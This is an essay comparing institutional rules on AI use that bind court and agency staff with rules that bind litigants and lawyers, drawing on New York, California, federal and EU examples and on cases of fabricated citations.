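# Rules on AI use that bind an institution's own staff and rules that bind the people who deal with it

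## Whom a rule on AI use can bind

Courts, securities regulators and medical boards now write rules on the use of artificial intelligence (AI). Some of these rules govern an institution's own officials and employees, and others govern the people who deal with it, such as litigants, lawyers, investors, firms, doctors and patients. The two kinds rest on different powers. A court can order its clerks to use one chatbot and avoid another, but it may have little power over a litigant who asks a chatbot to write a brief. New York's state courts illustrate the difference, because they wrote rules of both kinds within six months.

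The earlier rule on AI use is a staff rule, meaning that it binds only the institution's own people. Chief Administrative Judge Joseph Zayas announced it in October 2025 as an interim policy, and its text accompanies the New York State Unified Court System's *Chief Administrative Judge Zayas Unveils Policy for AI Use* (2025). It applies to all judges and nonjudicial employees, and covers everything they do on court-owned devices and any court work they do on other devices. They may use generative AI only after an initial training course, and only products that the courts' technology division has approved. They may not enter confidential or private information into a tool outside the courts' control, and they must review whatever a tool produces. Judges may not delegate their decisions to AI. The policy sets no penalty of its own.

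The later instrument, Part 161 of the court rules, is an outsider rule, meaning a rule that an institution imposes on people who deal with it but don't work for it. Zayas signed it in March 2026 and it took effect on 1 June. It covers the use of AI by "attorneys and parties" to prepare papers for any state court, in both civil and criminal cases. Lawyers commonly summarise it by saying that a filer need not disclose AI use and that whoever signs must verify the content. The second part of that summary needs a good deal of qualification.

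### One brief, from the litigant's desk to the judge's chambers

Suppose a self-represented litigant, a woman suing her landlord without a lawyer, asks a public chatbot to draft her brief. While she drafts, neither instrument restricts her. She may use any tool without training and may type in names, addresses and the docket number. The committee that drafted Part 161 considered a ban but rejected it, partly because people can now use AI without knowing it, as it explained in the New York State Unified Court System's *Annual Report to the Chief Judge and Chief Administrative Judge* (2025). A lawyer drafting the same brief would already owe duties of competence and confidentiality under the Rules of Professional Conduct. Neither instrument imposes any duty on the company that provides the chatbot.

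She then signs the brief and files it. By signing, she vouches under an older rule, Part 130, that the paper is not frivolous. Under the policy in Part 161, she should not have to mention the chatbot. The drafters limited that policy to filing, so a judge can still ask later about a suspicious passage. She must also follow any additional rules the judge has set for the courtroom, which New York lawyers call part rules. Part 161 does not cover evidence, so it does not apply to an AI-altered photograph attached as an exhibit.

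The landlord's lawyer receives a copy. Neither instrument requires that lawyer to look for fabricated citations, meaning references to cases, statutes or quotations that do not exist, but judges may expect it. *Courts in New York Continue to Crack Down on Attorneys' Faulty Reliance*, by the law firm Marshall Dennehey, quotes a 2026 opinion in which the Second Department, one of New York's intermediate appeals courts, criticised two sets of opposing lawyers for staying silent about fabrications in a plaintiff's brief. The court stressed that these lawyers were officers of the court, a status that a self-represented opponent lacks.

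Once the brief reaches chambers, the staff rule applies. A court attorney with the required training may ask Microsoft's Copilot Chat, which runs inside the courts' own account, for a summary. The attorney may not upload the brief to ChatGPT, even if the litigant wrote it there and it is in the public file. The policy forbids this because a judge might later seal the record, or the filer might have redacted it badly, and a public tool would make the exposure permanent. The first list of approved products included the free version of ChatGPT for material fit for public release. *AI and the Courts* (Lebovits, 2026), a New York judge's comparison of the two instruments, reports that by May 2026 the court system had taken it off the list and blocked it on court devices.

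Lebovits also points out that a court can observe its own staff's use of AI far more easily than a litigant's. Microsoft's system keeps a log of what court staff type into Copilot Chat, which administrators can retrieve for disciplinary purposes. From a litigant, the court usually has only the finished brief. Detection software misses some AI-written text and flags some human writing, and a careful editor can remove the stylistic signs of AI use. Drafts and prompts are the best evidence, but in *Assini v. Hayward* a New York court treated a self-represented party's prompts as conditionally protected litigation material.

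At the last step, the judge may use an approved tool for research or drafting but must decide the case personally. The interim policy does not require the judge to tell the parties that AI summarised their papers or drafted part of the opinion. The state's judicial-conduct rules make judges responsible for everything in their opinions but do not directly address generative AI. Some legislators find that insufficient. A bill from Senator Michelle Hinchey would prohibit judges from using fabricated legal authority in their decisions, according to Observer Today's *New bill aims to keep AI out of court opinions* (2026). Queens Daily Eagle's *New bill aims to hold NY judges accountable for AI-generated court errors* (2026) reports that the bill is meant to make reckless use subject to discipline.

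### What Part 161 makes binding

Zayas issued the operative text in the New York State Unified Court System's *Administrative Order of the Chief Administrative Judge of the Courts* (2026). Section 161.3 states a policy that courts should not prohibit filers from using AI consistently with their existing duties, or require them to disclose it on filing. This gives filers some protection and adds nothing to their obligations. It does not firmly bind judges, because section 161.4 lets each court adopt its own rule. In August 2026 Lebovits listed five trial judges in Brooklyn, Manhattan and Queens who required disclosure. One of them, Justice Aaron Maslow, wants every motion to state whether generative AI was involved and, if so, which tool and which passages.

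The duty to verify appears only in an appendix, as a model rule that a judge "is encouraged to adopt". The model rule is binding only where a judge has adopted it. There, any attorney or party who uses AI must review the paper they file and independently ensure that it contains no fabricated material, and their signature certifies that review. This is a verification rule, an outsider rule that requires checking whether or not the filer discloses AI use.

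The text of the order does not support reading the review duty as part of the statewide rule, but official and professional summaries have been unclear about this. A notice by the New York State Unified Court System (2026), published the day after Part 161 took effect, describes the duty as one the new rule imposes on attorneys, then adds that judges may adopt the model rule, write their own or have none. In *Is This AI Rule Necessary?*, the lawyer Alexander Paykin (2026) also treats the duty as part of a statewide rule. Connecticut's judges went further than New York's by requiring both attorneys and self-represented filers to verify AI output, according to Law360's *Connecticut Courts Require Verification Of AI Output In Filings*.

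New York's drafters stopped short because they wanted to respect each judge's authority over the courtroom while discouraging inconsistent part rules, which they had seen develop in the federal courts. They also thought that existing law already met most of the need. Bloomberg Law's *NY Court System Proposes Permissive AI Policy for Attorneys* (2026) quotes a passage in which the committee preferred a certification "implicit in the act of signing the paper" to a ban or a disclosure requirement.

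That argument holds for most civil cases. Under the New York State Unified Court System's *Part 130. Costs And Sanctions*, an attorney or self-represented party who signs a paper certifies, after an inquiry reasonable in the circumstances, that it is not frivolous. Frivolous conduct includes false statements of material fact and legal arguments wholly without merit. A court may order the offender to pay the other side's costs and may impose a sanction of up to $10,000 for each occurrence. The Second Department used this power, without needing an AI rule, in *Matter of Julien v. Arthur* on 27 May 2026, five days before Part 161 took effect. It fined a self-represented father $250 because his AI-drafted brief relied on a case that did not exist. New York Appellate Digest's *Father, Pro Se, Drafted His Appellate Brief with GenAI, Resulting in Citations* (2026) explains that he was allowed to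 draft the brief with AI and was sanctioned for failing to check the citation.

Part 130's exceptions, however, matter most for people without lawyers. The rule applies only to civil litigation, and it excludes small claims, town and village courts, and Family Court cases about juvenile delinquency, children in need of supervision and family offences. The Second Department's filing instructions, in the New York State Unified Court System's *Complying with the Signing Requirement*, confirm that the requirement does not cover criminal cases. A lawyer in an excluded case is still bound by the Rules of Professional Conduct, but a self-represented litigant may have very few duties that a court can enforce. The drafting committee conceded that such litigants "may not be governed by" all the rules that bind attorneys.

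A judge probably could not close that gap completely by adopting the model rule. The model rule warns of sanctions, but it derives the signer's certification from "existing authority", chiefly Part 130. New York courts have no inherent power to sanction litigants without a court rule or statute, according to *Motions For Sanctions And Related Costs*, a practice guide to civil drafting. A judge could disregard an invented case in a criminal defendant's self-written motion, but it is much less certain that the judge could also fine the defendant under a part rule alone.

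On 26 October 2026 the courts added a guide that urges lawyers to check AI output against established legal databases and to keep a written record of the checks, according to a Taiwanese news report, *紐約州法院祭AI指引 律師提交文件須防「幻覺」* (何, 2026). Because the guide is advisory, it does not change the legal position of lawyers or self-represented litigants.

### Four sources of authority

The New York rules rest on different powers, which other institutions also have. Employment, or public office in the case of judges, gives the most detailed control. It lets an institution choose the tools, require training and inspect the logs, but only for its own employees and judges.

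Power over those who appear in a proceeding begins when they file a paper or otherwise take part, and it can reach clients as well as lawyers. In *Deutsche Bank National Trust Co. v. LeTennier*, a January 2026 appeal with 23 fabricated cases across several filings, the court ordered counsel to pay $5,000 for the fabrications. It also ordered counsel and the client, who had filed several motions without counsel, to pay $2,500 each for pursuing a frivolous appeal, according to the New York State Bar Association's *Beyond the Mirage*. The power does not extend to a person who helps with a draft but never appears, or to the company whose chatbot wrote it.

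Licensing gives an authority a different kind of leverage, because it can punish a gatekeeper, a licensed person or firm through which others must pass, for what that gatekeeper lets through. Lawyers are gatekeepers for the clients who hire them, though litigants can often go to court without a lawyer. Loudon (2026) reports that in mid-2026 the Second Department ordered an attorney to pay $8,000 and his firm $2,500 over an unverified AI-assisted brief, and noted that the Attorney Grievance Committee could also review the matter. The possible disciplinary review may well be the greater threat. Paykin cites a Colorado lawyer whom the disciplinary authorities suspended for a year and a day after a similar episode.

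Membership alone gives a professional body less power over lawyers than a licence does. On 31 October, the New York State Bar Association approved its *Legal Ethics Guidelines for Lawyers’ Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), which include guidelines on verification and disclosure, but the association cannot take away anyone's right to practise. Neither membership nor licensing binds self-represented litigants, who account for most of the AI-tainted filings in United States courts, according to a database that Paykin cites. Judges can fine these litigants, but Bloomberg Law's *Judges Go Easy on Non-Lawyers’ AI Mistakes* (2026) reports that New York courts were not imposing large fines on non-lawyers.

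General law can reach further than any of these, because a legislature can bind people who never deal with the institution. Tool rules, which bind the developer or provider of an AI system regardless of who uses it, usually rest on general law. Paykin cites the European Union's AI Act, whose relevant provisions cover developers and deployers but not disclosure by litigants. A legislature can also regulate filers directly. A pending New York bill, A.8546, would require lawyers and self-represented litigants to include an affidavit with every paper they serve that was drafted with generative AI. Paykin objects that the bill's definition would cover spell-checkers and phone calendars, and that it provides no civil penalty and designates no enforcer. If so, courts would have little practical control over the filers it covers.

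| Source of authority | Whom it binds | Main sanctions | Whom it misses |
|---|---|---|---|
| Employment or public office | Staff, judges and other officials | Workplace or judicial discipline | All outsiders |
| Power over those who appear | Parties and their representatives | Costs, fines, rejected papers | Tool providers and helpers who never appear; some filers in excluded cases |
| Licence or membership | Lawyers, doctors, regulated firms | Suspension or loss of licence; expulsion from a membership body | People who act without a licensed intermediary |
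| General law | Whomever the statute names, including providers | Fines, liability, court orders | Anyone outside the statute's definitions or territory |

An AI agent is an AI system that takes actions such as filing or ordering with little or no human review of each step. It does not fit easily into this scheme because it holds no job or licence, and any penalty must fall on someone else, such as its principal (the person or firm it acts for).

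The four positions below differ on where an institution or legislature should place the main duty. One would have an institution bind its own staff first, since it controls their tools and is responsible for their decisions. Another would make everyone who appears before an institution take responsibility for AI-assisted content, whether or not they hold a professional licence. A third would put the duty on the licensed firms in between, which can supervise AI use and can lose their licences. The fourth would regulate the AI tool and its provider, because some people rely on AI output directly, with no licensed professional or public institution involved.

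## The case for binding the institution's own staff first

When a litigant's brief cites an invented case, the other side and the judge both have a chance to notice before anyone loses anything. But a court order that cites one binds the parties from the day the court issues it, and they have to obey it until someone gets it corrected. Grassley (2025), writing as chairman of the US Senate Judiciary Committee to a federal judge whose opinion contained invented quotations, argued that federal judges should meet a higher standard than the lawyers who appear before them because their rulings are binding.

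Staff rules are also easier to enforce, because an institution can choose and monitor the tools its own people use. It can require a second check before a document goes out, and dismiss a clerk who ignores the rules. A court with limited time for AI would probably achieve more by starting with its own staff.

Legitimacy is a separate reason to bind staff first. The public asks a losing party to accept the result because a person with legal authority weighed the arguments and will answer for the decision. If a model weighed them instead, the losing party no longer has that reason to accept the result, even if it is correct. A brief written by a model does no comparable damage, since nobody expects an advocate to be impartial. California's chief justice, Patricia Guerrero, calls the integrity of the judicial process the "guiding principle" for the courts' use of AI in a summary by the California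 Courts' Artificial Intelligence Task Force.

Courts can already penalize outsiders for what they file. The Administrative Office of the U.S. Courts (2025) reminded the Senate that Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure lets judges sanction a lawyer or self-represented litigant whose signed paper lacks a proper legal basis. Rule 11 does not apply to a judge who signs an order without checking it. It is up to the parties to ask the judge to correct the order or to appeal.

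### Two orders that went wrong in chambers

On 30 June 2025 Judge Julien Neals, of the federal district court in New Jersey, issued an opinion in a securities suit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later the defendants' lawyers sent him a list of errors, which Grassley's letter sets out. The opinion included quotations that did not appear in the court decisions it cited, and it said judges had denied motions to dismiss that they had granted. It also attributed two statements to the defendants that their lawyers said they had never made, including that CorMedix had "resolved all issues related to manufacturing". Securities suits often depend on what a company told investors, so an invented public statement is an especially serious error in such a case.

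Neals withdrew the opinion the day after the lawyers' letter and issued a new one on 19 August. In a letter that October, Neals (2025) explained that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for legal research without permission. His chambers already prohibited this, but only verbally, and the intern's law school prohibited it too. The court then docketed an early draft by mistake, before the usual review. Neals has since put the ban in writing and tightened the review. He believed the quick withdrawal had avoided irreparable harm, but this may be too optimistic. The Washington Times (2025) reported that, according to one of the lawyers who found the errors, litigants in other cases had already cited the opinion as precedent.

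Judge Henry Wingate, of the federal district court in southern Mississippi, had a similar problem in the same month. On 20 July he issued a temporary restraining order against a state law that limited the teaching of diversity, equity and inclusion in schools. The order named litigants who were not parties to the case and misquoted the law. The defendants filed an unopposed motion to correct the order, and Wingate replaced it on 23 July. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity, an AI search tool, to draft the order from public material on the docket, and that the court had then posted a draft without reviewing it. A second clerk now checks every draft before Wingate sees it, and staff print each cited case and attach it to the final version.

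These episodes support the view that institutions should bind their own staff first. The errors arose inside chambers, they affected the parties' rights at once, and each judge could change his own procedures without waiting for a legislature. The episodes also show how little a bare prohibition achieves, since Neals already had one. The more damaging failure in both chambers was that an unreviewed draft could reach the docket. A good review process would have caught the invented material whether a chatbot or a clerk had produced it.

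Opposing lawyers, who had clients to protect and time to check the citations, found the mistakes that the courts' own controls had missed. Neither judge concluded that he should regulate outsiders, and both wrote that they had no rules on litigants' use of AI.

### California's Rule 10.430

California adopted a statewide staff rule in the same month as the two withdrawals. Rule 10.430, set out in the Judicial Council of California's *Amendment to the California Rules of Court* (2025), took effect on 1 September 2025. It leaves each court to write its own policy but sets the minimum contents.

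California's superior courts (its trial courts), Courts of Appeal and Supreme Court must each adopt a policy on generative AI unless they prohibit their judges and staff from using it. Courts that allowed it had until 15 December 2025 to adopt a policy. Most of the 58 superior courts allowed it, according to *Where Calif. State Courts Landed On Generative AI Use Rules* (Sawicki, 2026).

The rule defines court staff as employees, contractors, volunteers and anyone else working for the court or on its behalf, which would include an intern like the one in New Jersey. A policy must cover staff use of generative AI for any purpose, but it need only cover judges' use for tasks outside their "adjudicative role", such as administration.

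A generative AI system counts as public if it lets anyone other than court staff or judges see the data that a court enters, or use that data to train AI. Its price and the number of people who can buy it don't matter. A paid service would be public if its vendor trained AI on the court's documents, and on a literal reading it might be public even if the vendor's engineers could only open them. Systems that a court creates or manages are exempt, including a court-run chatbot that answers the public's questions about court services.

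Subdivision (d) then lists what each policy has to contain.

| Clause | What the court's policy must do | How far it goes |
|---|---|---|
| (d)(1) | Prohibit staff and judges from entering confidential, personal identifying or other nonpublic information into a public system | Names examples such as birth dates, medical details and the addresses of witnesses; leaves court-run systems alone |
| (d)(2) | Prohibit the use of generative AI to discriminate unlawfully or to disparately impact people | Covers socioeconomic status as well as race, sex, age and similar categories |
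| (d)(3) | Require reasonable steps to verify AI material and correct errors | Applies to those who create the material and those who use it |
| (d)(4) | Require reasonable steps to remove biased, offensive or harmful content | Applies to the same people |
| (d)(5) | Require a clear label that names the system and describes its use | Only for work given to the public whose final version consists entirely of AI output |
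| (d)(6) | Require compliance with other laws, court policies and ethics rules | Adds no new standard of its own |

The disclosure clause in California's final rule is narrower than the one in its model policy of February 2025, which, according to the task force's summary, called for a label when a "substantial portion" of a public document came from AI. Under the final rule, a notice that a clerk generated with AI and then partly rewrote needs no label.

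California covers judging itself in a separate instrument, Standard 10.80, under which judges "should" keep nonpublic information out of public AI systems, take reasonable steps to verify AI material, including anything others prepared for them, and consider whether to disclose AI use in content for the public. A research attorney who drafts an order with AI must therefore verify it, while the judge who signs it is only advised to. This is odd if the reason to bind the institution's staff first is that the institution's decisions are binding. Judicial independence probably explains the difference, since administrators are wary of telling judges how to reach a ruling.

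Rule 10.430 also makes little use of an institution's control over its own staff, which is supposedly an advantage of staff rules. It does not require training, logs or audits, and it sets no penalty. But the advisory committee's comment allows individual courts to be stricter, for example by approving particular tools or limiting AI to particular tasks.

### Suggestions for federal judges, requirements for federal agencies

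The federal courts' guidance is weaker than California's rule. An AI task force of judges and court staff prepared interim guidance, which the Administrative Office sent to the whole federal judiciary on 31 July 2025, eight days after Neals and Wingate withdrew their orders. In its October letter, the Administrative Office called the contents "general, non-technical suggestions". The guidance cautions judges against delegating core judicial functions, including deciding cases, to AI and urges extreme caution when they use it on novel legal questions. It recommends that users independently verify all AI output and reminds them that they remain accountable for the work. It recommends only that they consider whether to disclose their use of AI, and to whom. It also encourages individual courts to define the tasks for which staff may use locally approved tools.

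In the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges’ Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, Grassley called for "more decisive, meaningful and permanent" policies. Nearly a year later, the judiciary had not issued them. InternetUA's *Судова система США готує нові правила використання ШІ* (2026), a Ukrainian report based on Reuters, describes a September briefing by Judge Sidney Thomas, who chairs the task force. The task force's 24 members had identified more than 60 issues and prepared 30 recommendations, and further guidance might follow within a year. The judiciary had never published the 2025 guidance, so the public knows it mainly from the letter to Grassley. The judiciary of England and Wales has been more open. In October 2026 its website carried the Courts and Tribunals Judiciary's *Position Statement on the Judicial use of Artificial Intelligence (AI)*, which covers judges' use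 of AI, the safeguards that apply and how the judiciary reviews its approach.

Executive agencies face firmer requirements. The White House's Office of Management and Budget issued memorandum M-25-21 on 3 April 2025. *Memo 25-21*, an entry in the AGORA database of AI policies, records that the memorandum applies mainly to government rather than to private companies. It covers the use of AI by agencies such as the Securities and Exchange Commission, but not by courts or state medical boards.

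The main duties concern "high-impact" AI. According to Akin Gump's *OMB Issues Memorandum on Accelerating Federal Use of AI*, a system is high-impact when its output is a principal basis for a decision with a "legal, material, binding, or significant effect on rights or safety". An agency must test such a system before using it, monitor it afterwards and keep a human in a position to intervene. According to Hunton's *OMB Issues Revised Policies on AI Use and Procurement by Federal Agencies*, it must also offer remedies or appeals to the people affected and stop using a system that does not meet the minimum requirements. An agency can waive a minimum practice but must publish the waiver with a justification. It must also publish an inventory of its AI uses at least once a year. According to JD Supra's *White House Unveils Updated AI Guidelines for Federal Agencies*, agencies had 365 days from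 the memorandum's issue to document compliance, which gave them until early April 2026.

M-25-21 shows that an institution can bind itself in some detail without discouraging its staff from using AI. The White House (2025) presented it as a way to speed up adoption by cutting bureaucracy and to increase public trust. Its weak point is probably the phrase "principal basis", because an official who reads an AI summary along with the rest of the file can plausibly say the summary was only one input, and the strictest duties would then not apply.

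### What federal judges say they do

Many federal judges' chambers were using AI before they had a settled policy on it. In *Artificial Intelligence in Federal Courts*, Jaitley, Linna and colleagues (2026) report a Northwestern University survey sent to a random sample of 502 of the 1,738 active bankruptcy, magistrate, district and appeals judges. They emailed the questionnaire in December 2025, and 112 judges (22.3%) responded.

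More than 60% of respondents had used at least one of twelve listed AI tools in their judicial work. Only 22.4% did so weekly or daily, and 38.4% never had. The 60% figure is uncertain because 51% later said they did not use AI in their work, including fifteen judges who had just reported using a listed tool. Some may have used it too rarely to think it counted, or may not have thought of an AI feature in a familiar legal database as AI. Legal research was the most common use, at 30%. Two judges said they used AI to make decisions.

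The rules for chambers staff varied widely. A third of judges permitted or encouraged AI use, 20.4% formally prohibited it, 17.6% discouraged it without a formal ban, and 24.1% had no official policy. These categories overlapped in practice. One judge who reported a formal prohibition let clerks use AI for research in Westlaw, a legal database, while another with no official policy did not allow staff to draft court documents with AI. The survey took place more than four months after the interim guidance was issued, so many judges had evidently not turned its suggestions into their own policies.

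Training was patchy too. Of the judges asked, 45.5% said court administrators had not offered them AI training, and 15.7% were unsure. Most judges who were offered training attended, which suggests the main problem was that too little was offered. Only 16.7% of district judges, who run most federal trials, had attended. Law360's *As Judicial AI Use Gains Steam, Training Lags* (2026) found similar unevenness in June 2026. Each of the 94 federal districts was responsible for its own policy, and the National Center for State Courts knew of no state court system that had mandated AI training for judges, though New York's interim policy requires people to take a course before using the technology.

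With 112 responses, the main figure has a sampling error of roughly plus or minus nine percentage points. Nonresponse is a bigger worry, because judges with a strong interest in AI, or a strong dislike of it, may have been more willing to answer. Response rates ranged from 33.7% among bankruptcy judges to 11.8% among appeals judges, only six of whom replied, so the survey provides almost no reliable information about appeals courts.

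Still, the results complicate the claim that institutions can easily supervise their own staff. Some judges did not know whether anyone else in their chambers used AI. One described a clerk's experiment in which an AI tool wrote a legal memo citing eleven cases, ten of them fake. Another did not use AI but received research findings from a spouse who did. A court could log and audit all AI use on its own systems, but this helps only if the court actually does it, and it would still miss AI use outside those systems, such as the spouse's.

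### Europe's list of high-risk uses

The European Union's AI Act makes a similar distinction between the court and the parties. Annex III lists high-risk uses of AI. Point 8(a) covers systems intended for use by a judicial authority, or on its behalf, to help it research and interpret facts and law and apply the law to the facts of a case. It also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover AI that parties or their lawyers use to prepare their own case, even though the same legal research model could be high-risk when a court adopts it.

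Many of the high-risk duties fall on the company that provides the system, so this is not purely a staff rule. But whether those duties arise depends on the user's public role, which fits the argument from power. The classification also depends on the system's intended use. A general chatbot that an intern opens without permission does not clearly qualify, so point 8(a) might have done little to prevent the error in New Jersey.

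The duties do not apply yet. An amending regulation has deferred the Act's obligations for stand-alone high-risk systems, including those in Annex III, from 2 August 2026 to 2 December 2027 (Gaikwad, Aragula et al., *Between Niti and Nyaya*, 2026).

### A duty that outsiders cannot enforce

The main objection to relying on staff rules is that a person affected by a decision may have no way to insist that officials follow them. Gaikwad and colleagues documented this problem in North Carolina. They interviewed nine members of the state's AI Leadership Council between April and September 2026. They also analysed 49 AI governance documents from 19 states, 31 of them from North Carolina. Their findings mainly concern state agencies rather than judges' chambers, but the legal problem is the same.

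North Carolina's Responsible Use Framework says that an agency "shall provide notice to those who may be impacted by its use" of AI, but also that the framework creates no right enforceable against the state. If an agency uses AI to help assess a benefits claim and never tells the claimant, it has broken its own rule, but the claimant cannot invoke the rule against it. Gaikwad and colleagues found no AI-specific right in force that would let the claimant learn that the state had used AI, challenge its role or have an AI error corrected. A roadmap that the state released in July 2026 recommends a public feedback mechanism by December 2026 and disclosure in benefits decisions by March 2027, but its recommendations are advisory.

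They also warn of "legitimacy before protection", in which inventories and published plans may earn public trust, and legislators may then treat the problem as solved before anyone outside government has a remedy. They present this as a risk to test and do not claim to have shown it.

The other staff rules are open to the same criticism. Rule 10.430 does not give litigants a complaint procedure, and the federal guidance consists of unpublished suggestions. M-25-21 does better because it requires remedies or appeals, but Gaikwad and colleagues point out that it dropped the notice and opt-out requirements of the 2024 memorandum it replaced. A person who does not know that AI played a part has little reason to raise it on appeal.

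Defenders of staff rules can reply that people already have general remedies and often don't need a special one for AI. An applicant for public assistance in North Carolina can appeal to a county hearing, then to a state hearing, then to a court. The defendants in New Jersey got the faulty order withdrawn with a letter, and those in Mississippi did so with an ordinary motion. They did not have to prove that anyone had used AI, because a false quotation is an error whatever its source. Staff duties can also be enforced through supervision and discipline, without giving anyone a right to sue. Gaikwad and colleagues accept this but ask who can act when that oversight fails.

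Staff rules are also quicker to introduce, because a governor or chief judge can impose one alone, whereas a right to sue usually needs a statute. Two North Carolina bills with enforcement provisions had not advanced since 2025. But whoever can issue a staff rule can usually withdraw it quickly too, as happened with the federal notice requirement.

The reply is convincing when the error is visible in the decision itself and the person affected has a lawyer to find it, as CorMedix did with a defence team from Willkie Farr & Gallagher, a large law firm. The reply is much less convincing when AI influences a decision without leaving a false citation behind. InternetUA reports that people without lawyers filed 49% of appeals last year in the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court covering the western states, often by hand, and that the court uses AI to turn handwritten papers into readable text.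 If the software dropped a line from someone's argument and no one compared the transcript with the original, the appellant might lose the point without learning why. A duty on court staff to check the transcript would help, but the appellant could hold them to it only if the court disclosed the transcription and let the appellant correct it.

Institutions could keep their staff rules and close much of this gap by pairing the staff's duty with a right for the people affected. For many high-risk systems, the EU's AI Act lets a person significantly affected by a decision based on the system's output ask for an explanation of the AI's role. Colorado's 2026 AI law, which Gaikwad and colleagues suggest as one model for North Carolina, gives consumers notice, correction and human review. Consumers cannot sue under it, but the state attorney general can enforce it.

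## The case for binding everyone who files papers with a court

A court's rules for its own staff don't cover the papers that arrive from outside, and the court has to deal with those papers whether or not anyone has checked them. American judges mostly decide cases on the arguments and authorities the parties give them. When a brief cites a case, the opposing lawyer, a law clerk and sometimes the judge have to look it up. If the case doesn't exist, each of them must search long enough to be sure. The main reason to put the duty to check on the filer is that the filer can find the error with one search before anyone else spends time on it, and usually knows which passages came from a chatbot.

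Courts also already have the power to impose this duty. A person who files a paper is asking the court to do something, so the court can attach conditions to the request. Those conditions can bind people without lawyers, who file most of the AI-tainted papers and are not subject to any licensing authority.

People who accept all this still disagree about whether courts need new rules. Some think the duties that already come with signing a filing are enough. Others want rules that mention AI, ranging from a duty to verify, to a duty to disclose, to an outright ban.

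### What a signature certifies under Rule 11

Rule 11 of the Federal Rules of Civil Procedure governs the papers people file in civil cases in federal trial courts.

First, at least one lawyer must sign every pleading, written motion and other paper, and a party without a lawyer must sign personally. The court must strike an unsigned paper unless the filer promptly corrects the omission.

The second step is the inquiry. Anyone who signs a paper, files it or later argues from it certifies it to the best of their knowledge after "an inquiry reasonable under the circumstances". They certify that they have no improper purpose, such as harassment, that the legal arguments rest on existing law or on a serious argument for changing it, and that the factual claims and denials have a basis in evidence. An invented case isn't existing law, and a filer who never looked it up will struggle to show a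 reasonable inquiry.

The third step is the sanction. An opponent who wants one must serve a separate motion, then wait 21 days before filing it so that the other side can withdraw the paper. A judge can also start the process without a motion, by ordering the filer to explain why the court should not impose a sanction. The sanction may be no harsher than needed to deter the filer and others in a similar position from doing the same. It can be a reprimand, compulsory training, a fine paid to the court or, if the opponent asked for them, the opponent's legal fees.

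Rule 11 applies equally to people without lawyers, as the law firm Davis Wright Tremaine's *AI-Generated Claims Become Litigation Pressure* (2026) reminds businesses. In one respect it is harsher on them, because a judge may fine a self-represented litigant for a baseless legal argument but may not fine a represented client for one (the lawyer pays instead). But what counts as a reasonable inquiry depends on the circumstances, and judges may consider a person's lack of legal training when they choose a sanction.

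In *Hanson v. Nest Home Lending*, a 2025 case in the federal District of Colorado, Magistrate Judge Kathryn Starnella applied Rule 11 to plaintiffs who appeared to have used AI for many, if not all, of their filings. Their complaint cited a Colorado decision, *Reagan v. Investors Mtg. Co.*, that does not exist, and the volume and page they gave for it belonged to a different case. The plaintiffs argued that they had acted in good faith, but Starnella found that they had violated the rule, according to a summary by the law firm Ropes & Gray.

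Self-represented people do not face professional discipline because, as Bloomberg Government's *Pro Se Workers’ AI Assists Lead Courts to Warnings, Sanctions* points out, they are not subject to lawyers' ethical rules. The usual advice to judges is to balance enforcement against access to justice. A fine also has little effect on someone with no money. Davis Wright Tremaine suggests that a sanctions order may still deter such a person, and that it gives the next court useful background if the same person sues again. A court can also require people who repeatedly file meritless cases in bad faith to get a judge's approval before any new lawsuit.

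*An Overview of GenAI Issues in the Courtroom* notes that Rule 11 does not cover AI use in discovery, the stage at which the parties exchange evidence. A separate federal rule does treat a signature on discovery papers as a similar certification. Rule 11 also does not govern appeals, criminal cases or state courts, which have to rely on their own rules and powers.

### A self-represented appellant in the Tenth Circuit

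The Tenth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Colorado, Oklahoma and four other states, decided *Moore v. City of Del City* in 2025. Rashonna Moore had sued her employer, a city in Oklahoma, for race and age discrimination. The trial court dismissed her federal claims because she had missed a 300-day deadline for complaining to the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the federal agency that handles such charges. She appealed without a lawyer. Her brief argued that she had sued in time, which was true but irrelevant, and did not address the deadline she had missed.

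Her brief cited eleven cases that the judges could not find in Westlaw and two real cases that did not support what she said about them. The court ordered her to supply copies of the eleven or explain how they had got into her brief, to identify any AI tools, prompts and outputs she had used, and to answer under oath by 31 October.

Moore replied on 17 November in a notarised statement that she had not sworn under penalty of perjury. She neither admitted nor denied using AI. She blamed "inconsistencies" between citation formats and cited another case, *Cohen v. United States*, to show that courts do not treat such inconsistencies as bad faith. *Cohen* did not exist either, and its citation led to the middle of an unrelated civil rights decision.

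On 3 December 2025 the court affirmed the dismissal on the merits and, in the alternative, dismissed the appeal as a sanction. It did not fine her, but it ordered her, in any future filing there, to state under penalty of perjury whether she used generative AI and to verify that every case she cites exists. The court will strike any filing that doesn't comply.

The judges based the sanctions on their inherent power to manage their docket and on an appellate rule that requires a brief to cite supporting authority. They found "nothing inherently problematic" in using generative AI for legal work, and said the main misuse was Moore's failure to check that the cases were real. In a footnote they added that if she had invented the citations herself, that would have been "even worse" and the sanctions would have been the same. The wrong was therefore filing unchecked authorities, and the court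 did not need to prove that a machine had written them.

The case is less useful as a measure of severity, because Moore had already lost on the merits and the alternative dismissal left her no worse off. Her lack of a law licence probably did affect how the court treated her. Two months later the same court considered the case of Kusmin Amarsingh, a Maryland lawyer pursuing her own discrimination claims against Frontier Airlines, who admitted using AI to draft a brief that cited several nonexistent cases. The court fined her $1,000 and sent its decision to Maryland's disciplinary authorities, according to Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Sanctions Lawyer Over AI-Hallucinated Errors* (2026). In March the Tenth Circuit (2026) only warned a litigant named Biglow, who appeared to have misused AI in his reply brief and several motions.

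### Whether existing duties are enough

*Moore* gives some support to the view that courts need no new rules, since the judges found they had ample power to act without one. The Fifth Circuit, the federal appeals court for Texas, Louisiana and Mississippi, had reached a similar conclusion in 2024, when it dropped a proposed rule after criticism from lawyers. The proposal, reproduced in The Volokh Conspiracy's *5th Circuit Seeks Comment on Proposed AI Rule*, would have required lawyers and unrepresented filers to certify either that they had used no generative AI in drafting a document or that they had reviewed all the generated text. Coale and Jindal objected in *Fifth Circuit's Proposed Generative AI Rule* that the certificate would largely duplicate existing rules and might produce "satellite litigation", or side disputes about the certificate.

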